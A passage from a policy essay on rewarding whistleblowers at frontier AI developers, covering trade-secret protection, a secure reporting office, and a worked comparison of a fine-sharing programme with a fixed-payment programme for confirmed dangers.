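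Awards could attract people with technical expertise. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Whistleblowers Would Get Awards Under California Bill* (2026) reports that the state's privacy agency backed a bill to reward privacy whistleblowers in February, hoping to hear from more technically sophisticated people. A technically skilled insider can show investigators which test to repeat and what result to expect. But the EU's AI Office offers specialist knowledge and confidentiality without awards, and AIWI thinks those may be enough to attract reports even from California.

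### Keeping secrets

A report about a model may contain information worth billions to a competitor, or instructions that would help a terrorist. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Public reports of dangerous abilities could also help others reproduce them.

A designated government office would reduce both risks. LawAI suggests the Commerce Department's export bureau, which had been gathering information from frontier developers. The office could receive reports on secure systems and let only a few reviewers see the technical details. Wilson and colleagues add that an employee may not need to reveal a trade secret. She can report that a model failed 60 of 100 safety tests without explaining how the company trained it.

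If the programme paid for reports of dangers that break no law, Congress would first have to extend the protection in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which covers only reports of suspected violations. Otherwise, an employee who sent proof of such a danger to the office might qualify for an award and still face a lawsuit from her employer.

Gitau and colleagues also want to protect people who warn the public when a danger is imminent or official channels have failed. A programme could protect these people without paying them. If it paid for public warnings too, people would have a financial reason to publish dangerous details before anyone had checked them.

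### Two sample programmes

The first design below pays from fines and follows the SEC's model. The second pays fixed sums for dangers.

| Choice | Programme A: a share of fines | Programme B: payments for dangers |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewards | Breaches of a federal AI safety law, including hiding test results from the regulator | Serious dangers that experts confirm, lawful or not |
| Source of money | Fines of up to 3 percent of revenue, with a minimum of $10 million | A yearly levy on frontier developers |
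| Award | 10 to 30 percent of the sum collected | $500,000, $2 million or $5 million, depending on the danger |
| Cap | $30 million per case | $5 million per danger |
| Several reporters | Share according to what each adds | Share equally if they report together; later reporters earn a part only for new facts |
| Internal report | Encouraged with a larger share | Required on the same day, unless the company would destroy evidence |
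| Lookback | 120 days | Ten days, starting from any specific written warning |
| Who decides | The agency, with a right of appeal to a court | Two separate teams of experts with access to the model |
| Secrets | Reports go only to the agency | Reports go only to a secure office, under a wider trade secret exemption |

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue learns that users can defeat a new model's safeguards in minutes and get help with making a pathogen. It releases the model anyway and tells the regulator that the safeguards held. An engineer then reports the developer.

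Programme A might lead to a fine of $500 million, or 1 percent of revenue. A 20 percent share would be $100 million, so the whistleblower would receive the maximum award of $30 million. If payment takes five years, the award would be worth about $23.5 million on the day she reports, at a discount rate of 5 percent. Programme B might pay her $5 million within four months. If the developer had told the regulator the truth and released the model anyway, she would still receive $5 million under Programme B but might receive nothing under Programme A.

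Programme A could fail if the agency seldom imposed fines. A government that regards a developer as important to national security may not want to take $500 million from it, and a new administration could cut the enforcement staff. Each large fine would probably lead to years of litigation, so employees might see colleagues lose their jobs long before anyone received an award. The lookback could also be too long for an urgent danger. An engineer could follow all of the programme's rules and let her company investigate for 119 days while the public used the model.

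Programme B avoids those problems but is easier to cheat. Because it doesn't require the company to pay a fine, an engineer could secretly train a model to be dangerous and have a friend report it. The two would share $5 million, and the company would suffer the damage. The office could refuse to pay anyone who created a danger or conspired with someone who did, but only if it found out. Researchers might also stop fixing problems as part of their normal work if they could earn more by reporting them.

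The office could also run out of money or lose people's trust. Ten $2 million awards a year would cost $20 million, and 200 reviews at $50,000 each would add $10 million. Frontier developers could easily afford a levy to cover this, but they would have a reason to lobby for a reduction whenever the office criticised one of them. If the office's experts confirmed a danger that didn't exist or dismissed a real one, employees and legislators might stop believing them.
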